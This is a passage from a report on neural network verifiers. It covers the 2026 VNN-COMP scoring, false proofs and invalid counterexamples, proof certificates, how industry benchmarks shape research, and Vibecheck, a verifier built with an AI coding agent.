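The table counts both invalid counterexamples, which a single run of the network exposes, and false proofs, which are far more dangerous. Most of Agate's errors are probably invalid counterexamples caused by its last-minute bug, since it produced no valid ones in the whole track. For NeuralSAT and nnenum, the published counts do not show how many of their errors were false proofs.

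The counts also include only errors that somebody could demonstrate. If one tool wrongly reports "proved" and every other tool does the same or times out, nobody notices the error. ACT, for example, received no penalty for its 200 proofs for vision transformers, although no other tool confirmed all of them.

Rounding also complicates the penalties. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance. For example, the toy network satisfies the property "y is at most 1" for every x between −1 and 1. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the input x = 1.0001 would have counted as a counterexample, although it lies outside the permitted range. One tool could then correctly prove the property while another received credit for refuting it.

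Under the stricter check introduced in 2026, a counterexample that passes only because of the tolerance on the output still earns full points, but it can't be used to penalise another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that very close cases still depend on the rounding in ONNX Runtime. A company can run every counterexample on the product's own software, which is a more relevant reference.

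### Benchmarks with known answers

The 2026 version of SoundnessBench, the benchmark with planted counterexamples, has 60 queries. Five tools each proved 14 of them. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of the others, Vibecheck for 39, PyRAT for seven and CORA for none. The developers of α,β-CROWN also designed the benchmark, so they may have been better prepared for it than other teams.

CORA had no penalty there, because leaving a query undecided is sound, while NeuralSAT found 13 counterexamples and had eight penalties.

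SAT ReLU encodes logic puzzles as neural networks. Each puzzle has a list of true-or-false variables and a set of conditions on them, and the designer knows whether any assignment meets all the conditions. The network's first output reaches 1 only for such an assignment. A second output rules out inputs between 0 and 1, which would otherwise count as partly true. The property is violated exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

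Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, build queries in which the network is certain to be robust. One of their methods uses pairs of neurons that share an input s but have different constants b and c, with b larger than c. The difference

ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c)

can never be negative. A verifier that bounds the two neurons separately may still compute a negative lower limit, and the query becomes harder as more pairs are added. The correct answer stays the same, so any tool that reports a violation is wrong.

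Tests of this kind revealed several numerical tolerance problems and an implementation bug in popular verifiers. A company evaluating a tool should use both these tests, which can expose false violations, and planted counterexamples, which expose false proofs. Neither would expose a bug in an operation that only the company's network uses.

Rounding inside the verifier can also cause false proofs. Szász and colleagues repeated an older attack that exploits errors in the optimisation solvers some tools use. It produced false proofs in MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, but not in β-CROWN's 64-bit versions, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly or DeepZ.

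### How a proof certificate works

A mature verifier is a large program that runs on several platforms, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes verifying one directly as close to infeasible. The verifier can instead produce a proof certificate, which is a record of the steps in its proof. A much simpler program, the proof checker, then confirms each step, so users have to trust only the checker.

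The toy network shows what the record contains. To prove "y is at most 1.5", the verifier looks for an input with y of at least 1.5 and splits the range at x = 0. For x of at least 0, the network computes y = x, and a violation would have to satisfy four inequalities:

| Inequality | Where it comes from | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 1 | the input range | 1 |
| −x ≤ 0 | the split | 0 |
| y − x ≤ 0 | the network | 1 |
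| −y ≤ −1.5 | the violation | 1 |

Multiplying each inequality by its number and adding the results cancels x and y and leaves 0 ≤ −0.5, which is false, so no violation can exist in this case. The same argument covers the other half of the range, where y = −x.

According to Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. In general, if the inequalities are Az ≤ b, the multipliers λ must satisfy

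λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0.

The complete procedure has these steps:

1. The verifier saves its tree of splits.
2. For every case at the end of the tree, it saves the multipliers. If it tightened any limits along the way, it also saves the reason for each.
3. The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole input range.
4. It rebuilds the inequalities for each case from the network and the property.
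5. It checks the multipliers and confirms that the sum is a contradiction.

Finding the multipliers can take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the time to check one case grows in proportion to the number of nonzero coefficients in the inequalities and the length of the fractions involved.

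The checker can have faults too. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can have the same rounding problems as the verifier. Researchers have since built a checker in a language in which they can both run a program and prove it correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* calls it the first certified proof checker for neural network verification. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes that solvers export their multipliers as exact fractions, so that the checker never has to round.

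### The size of certificates

The main obstacle is the size of the proofs. Suppose each ReLU contributes roughly four inequalities. An ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs then needs about 1,200 multipliers per case, so a proof with 100,000 cases would contain 120 million numbers and take up about one gigabyte at eight bytes per number. With 25,000 ReLUs and the same number of cases, the proof would take up about 80 gigabytes. Real proofs can be smaller because many multipliers are zero, or larger because they also have to justify the tightened limits.

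*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents methods that shrink certificates by removing facts that the verifier derived but the final proof does not need. In the toy example, the inequality −x ≤ 0 has a multiplier of zero, so the proof could omit any steps the verifier had taken to derive it. The best method reduced proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to the verification time.

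*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes proving the property on a smaller, simplified network instead of the original. The certificate must also show that the simplified network's outputs include everything the original could produce. The method should make proofs much shorter, but the paper describes work in progress.

Nobody appears to have published certificates for networks as large as VGG16. Ladner and colleagues list requiring certificates for "proved" results as a longer-term goal of the competition. Until the fastest tools can produce certificates at scale, a company that wants them will probably have to limit them to small networks and its most critical properties. In those cases, certificates could also spare the company from qualifying the whole verifier.

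A proof can be valid but apply to the wrong network. This can happen if the verifier misreads the ONNX file and the checker takes its inequalities from the verifier, so the checker has to read the file itself. Even then, a proof checked in exact fractions covers the network as computed without rounding, so the company still needs an allowance for rounding on its device.

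## How industrial needs reach academic research

University groups and public research institutes build most neural network verifiers, so companies depend largely on academic researchers for the features they need. A company can influence this research by publishing a test problem, working with researchers on a product, or contributing money. Of these, joint projects have most clearly led to changes in the tools.

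### Benchmarks from companies

VNN-COMP invites companies and researchers to propose benchmarks based on important real-world problems. The proposer supplies ONNX networks, VNN-LIB properties and a way to generate new queries from a random seed. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the competition develops the field's common standards, so a company whose benchmark is accepted shows its problem to most of the leading tool developers.

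Collins Aerospace proposed its bearing monitor as a benchmark in 2022 to bring verification researchers and the aerospace industry closer together. Ten of the 13 tools in 2026 have results for it. There is less evidence that it has influenced verification methods. The developers of nnenum, one of the tools that decided every query, reduced its memory use for convolutional layers in 2026, and the Collins networks contain such layers. This may be a coincidence, because many other benchmarks contain them too and the developers do not mention Collins as a reason.

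When Ladner and colleagues published the 2026 results, they had not received a description of Collins's second benchmark, which has 1.2 million inputs. So researchers who rely on their report can't tell which product requirement the benchmark's six queries represent.

ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision avoidance prototype, has had a more visible influence, and for almost a decade it has shaped what researchers test. Its original queries are still in the competition, and ReluSplitter uses some of them to create harder ones. Two new benchmarks in 2026, on monotonicity and on networks with the same structure, also use ACAS Xu.

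Few companies propose benchmarks. Teams that entered a tool in 2026 had proposed 13 of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track, and a company had proposed one. One obstacle is that the organisers publish every network and property, but companies may want to keep some details confidential, as Elbit does with the ranges in its blur property. Another is that a benchmark enters the regular track only if at least half of the tool developers vote for it. The second Collins benchmark did not get enough votes.

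### Joint projects and sponsorship

When researchers work on a company's network, they often have to change their tool before they can produce any result. Boeing's object detector was too large for Venus, so the team rewrote the step that sets up the queries. The Confiance.ai programme needed results for industrial images, so PyRAT's developers made the tool run on GPUs and use less memory. In both cases, the researchers give the industrial network as the reason for the change. ForMuLA, the joint project of EASA and Collins, produced evidence for a regulator, but its published summary mentions no tool changes.

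PyRAT's developers had already described its GPU support in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, although the tool ran on a machine without a GPU in the 2025 competition. It ran on one with a GPU in 2026, but the date of that change alone doesn't show that it was a response to recent demand.

Safe Intelligence and MathWorks contributed money for computing in 2026. The time limits of all the queries add up to 147.5 hours per tool, so 13 tools could have used more than 1,900 hours if each had entered every benchmark and used all its time. Ladner and colleagues describe the cost of renting the machines as high, and reducing it was one reason for publishing the evaluation platform.

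The sponsors therefore helped make the comparison possible, but there is no evidence that they changed its content. VNN-COMP offers sponsors a logo on its materials and the chance to support cash prizes, and its list of benefits does not include a vote on benchmarks. VNN-LIB 2.0 was introduced in the competition in the same year as this sponsorship, but its developers were responding to faults researchers had found in the old format. For the research itself, Ladner and colleagues mainly thank public funders, including the US Air Force, DARPA and the national science foundations of the United States and Germany.

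### What earns points

A tool gets 10 points for each correct answer within the time limit, whether it proves the property or finds a counterexample. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gets nothing for an undecided query. The organisers then divide each tool's points on a benchmark by the best tool's points and multiply by 100, so every benchmark has the same weight.

These rules match the needs that companies and other users of verification tools describe only in part:

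| Need | How it affects the 2026 score |
|---|---|
| Size | Points for every decided query on a large network |
| Usable failure reports | No points for anything beyond the counterexample |
| Pipeline fit | No points, but every tool must install and run automatically |
| Tolerance to updates | No points for reusing work from an older version |
| Trust in the result | 150 points lost for every error that somebody demonstrates |

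The rules limit the reward for size by capping the combined time limits of a benchmark's queries at six hours, although two benchmarks exceeded this cap in 2026. Elbit allowed four hours for each blur query, so a benchmark with the same limit could contain only one such query. A single query from Airbus's runway study could exceed the cap.

Tools earn no extra points for finishing before the time limit, because the organisers dropped the time bonus in 2025. The organisers also adjust the limits for each tool's startup time, so developers gain no points by shortening it. Solving speed and startup time would both matter in an automated build with hundreds of short queries. Benchmark designers can still encourage speed by setting short limits. CORA's developers did so in their own benchmark because they consider verification that takes days hard to justify.

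The penalty for errors looks severe, since one wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones. But a team that is 95% sure of an answer still gains by reporting it, with an average of

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 150 = 2 points.

The break-even point is 93.75%. An engineer who relies on a proof for a safety-critical function needs much more certainty than that.

A tool that wrongly reports a proof is not penalized unless somebody finds a counterexample. SobolBox, whose proofs are unsound by design, got the full 100 points on two benchmarks. On the vision transformer benchmark, other tools were scored against ACT's 200 unconfirmed proofs, which reduced α,β-CROWN's score to 61.5.

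Because each benchmark has equal weight, an extra answer is worth far more on some benchmarks than on others. On the traffic sign benchmark, α,β-CROWN found 14 more counterexamples than Vibecheck, which was worth 38.9 points. The same number of extra answers on the safeNLP text classifiers would have been worth 1.3 points. Equal weighting encourages developers to cover many kinds of network, which helps companies with unusual ones, but the weights don't reflect how many products use each kind.

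### What the organisers may change

Ladner and colleagues list several ideas for later competitions, and some of them would bring the rules closer to what companies need:

- Less tuning by the developers would reward tools that work well without expert settings.
- A batch mode would suit automated builds.
- Stricter soundness checks, and eventually a required proof certificate for each "proved" result, would make the answers easier to trust.
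- Benchmarks that stay the same from year to year would show how much the tools have improved.

In 2026 the organisers implemented several such ideas from the previous year, including more automation and a requirement that tools supply their counterexamples. However, none of the new ideas would reward tools for explaining failures better or reusing proofs after an update.

A change in competition rules can quickly influence what developers work on. PyRAT's team extended the tool to handle properties that involve several networks for the 2026 competition, because VNN-LIB 2.0 allows them. If the organisers added pairs of old and new networks and gave tools a short time limit for the second, developers would have a similar reason to work on verifying updated networks. The new benchmark on ACAS Xu networks with the same structure may be a step towards this, since it appears to compare two networks.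 α,β-CROWN decided all 50 of the benchmark's queries.

### Are benchmarks reshaped to suit the tools?

One criticism of the competition is that its designers change realistic problems until the tools can handle them. Their own descriptions support this:

| Benchmark | Original problem | What the designers changed |
|---|---|---|
| NN4Sys | A database index made of a tree of networks | Trained one larger network to replace the tree |
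| YOLO | A full object detector | Replaced its main part with a much smaller network |
| Vision transformers | Deep networks with many attention heads (parts that relate regions of an image) | Cut the number of layers and heads, and replaced one standard component |
| Drone stability | A controller and the physics of a drone | Trained a small ReLU network to imitate the physics |
| MetaRoom | A camera moving in one direction | Gave each pixel its own lower and upper limit |

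NN4Sys describes the original applications as having "sophisticated structures that are hard to verify". The complete NN4SysBench suite covers six uses of neural networks in computer systems, including internet congestion control, while the competition version covers three. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 queries in the competition version, but those proofs do not cover the original tree of networks.

The drone benchmark has the same weakness as Elbit's blur query, because its proofs apply to an imitation. With MetaRoom's change, by contrast, a proof still covers the real camera movement, because the limits contain every image along the way. But the limits also contain many images that no camera movement would produce, so the tools have to prove more than a robot needs.

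Benchmark designers sometimes adjust the property too. In the power grid benchmark, they chose the size of the disturbance and the permitted violation by testing whether a simple attack could easily find a failure. A grid operator would instead base these numbers on what the grid can tolerate. The designers acknowledge that their disturbance does not exactly follow physical laws.

Some designers make their benchmarks harder on purpose, as with the CIFAR-100 images and ReluSplitter. Whether they make the queries easier or harder, designers want ones that some tools can decide and others can't, because only those distinguish the tools. This is reasonable for a competition, but a benchmark's difficulty then depends more on what current tools can do than on what a product needs.

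### Whether small problems lead to larger ones

Researchers can reply that methods developed on small problems later work on larger ones. ACAS Xu supports this. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query.

The clipping method in α,β-CROWN is a more specific example. Its developers reported in 2025 that it cut running time by more than half on stability problems for controllers, which have few inputs. They also built it to work with splits of neurons, which suit image classifiers.

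The competition also became more demanding between 2025 and 2026:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools in the final ranking | 7 | 13 |
| Benchmarks in the regular track | 16 | 24 |
| Benchmarks in the extended track | 9 | 6 |
| First place | α,β-CROWN | α,β-CROWN |
| Second place | NeuralSAT | Vibecheck |
| Third place | PyRAT | PyRAT |

Seven benchmarks moved from the extended track to the regular one, including VGG16, YOLO, the vision transformers and the power grid. This means that at least half of the tool developers were willing to have their tools judged on these problems, up from fewer than half a year earlier.

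The scores don't measure how much the tools improved, because a score of 100 means only that no other tool did better that year. NeuralSAT allows a rough comparison because both competition reports list the same version of its code. It came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026, which suggests that other tools improved. But the benchmarks and the checks on counterexamples also changed, and without its penalties NeuralSAT would have come third instead of fourth.

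The weak point in the researchers' reply is that the simplified networks have not grown as the tools have improved. The YOLO model and the two transformers have the same reduced designs in 2026 as in 2025. This makes sense for the transformers, because α,β-CROWN still left many of their queries undecided. But it decided nearly all the YOLO queries, so a larger YOLO model would now be more informative. The tool also decided every query in 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks, including NN4Sys. The designers could restore some of what they removed from these benchmarks, starting with the original tree of networks in the NN4Sys database index.

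### Vibecheck and cheaper tool-building

Vibecheck shows how quickly a small team can now build a leading verifier. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It came second in the regular track with 2,278.6 points, against 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of work by a much larger group. Vibecheck had the best score, alone or tied, on 15 of the 24 benchmarks and received no penalties. It also came second in the extended track, with 574 points against 600.

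The same laboratory's older verifier, nnenum, came eleventh with 489.3 points. That comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because nnenum ran without a GPU and entered only about half the benchmarks.

Vibecheck mostly combines known techniques, such as bound propagation, zonotopes and mixed-integer programming. Its developers describe only its GPU-based branch and bound as possibly new. They are experts; Bak, for example, helped develop nnenum and is one of the competition's general chairs. The result shows that experts no longer need years of programming to turn published methods into a fast tool, but it does not show that a company without specialists could do the same.

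This could matter most for features that bring little academic credit. A researcher can publish a paper about tighter bounds, but probably not one about a better installer or a clearer error message. The competition has reduced this problem somewhat by letting developers publish short papers about their tools and benchmarks, but its scoring still does not count usability improvements. Vanderbilt University rebuilt its verifier NNV in Python as n2v to make it easier to adopt, which removed the need for a MATLAB licence. In the 2026 competition, n2v came eighth, three places behind NNV.

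Faster programming does not automatically lead to the features companies need. Vibecheck's developers used the time they saved to compete for points, as most entrants would. Their competition entry describes methods for deciding queries but does not mention failure reports or reuse after an update, and the tool still needs a Gurobi licence.

Other projects put more effort into engineering. alabsystems' *ny*, a new open-source verifier, reads six model formats, accounts for rounding errors and runs the network on every counterexample before reporting it. It decides queries without an outside solver, so users need no solver licence. However, its developers call it research software under active development and do not say whether AI wrote any of it. It did not take part in the 2026 competition.

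AI agents can also operate existing tools. *FM Meets AI* introduces instructions that let agents such as Claude Code choose a formal verification tool, run it in an isolated environment and interpret the result, without manual setup. The instructions cover tools for verifying ordinary software. Similar instructions for neural network verifiers could spare a product team much of the work of installing and configuring those tools.

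How much a coding agent can contribute depends on whether it can test its own work. It can catch a verifier's error immediately by running a query with a known answer. Reuse of earlier verification work after an update is almost as easy to test, because the reused run should give the same answer as a fresh one in less time. File conversion and batch processing have similarly clear tests. These are the needs that coding agents are most likely to meet soon.

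An agent can write a failure report in seconds, but only an engineer who knows the product can judge whether it names the right cause or suggests a sensible next step. A company that wants better reports would have to supply examples of failed checks and say which explanations helped. It could do this privately, with its own agents and an open-source verifier, without waiting for researchers to take an interest in the problem.

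The company would then have to maintain the result and check it carefully. *FM Meets AI* warns that AI-written code can look correct but contain subtle errors. Such an error in a report generator wastes an engineer's time, but in the verifier itself it could produce a false proof. Proof certificates are therefore even more necessary for an AI-written verifier.
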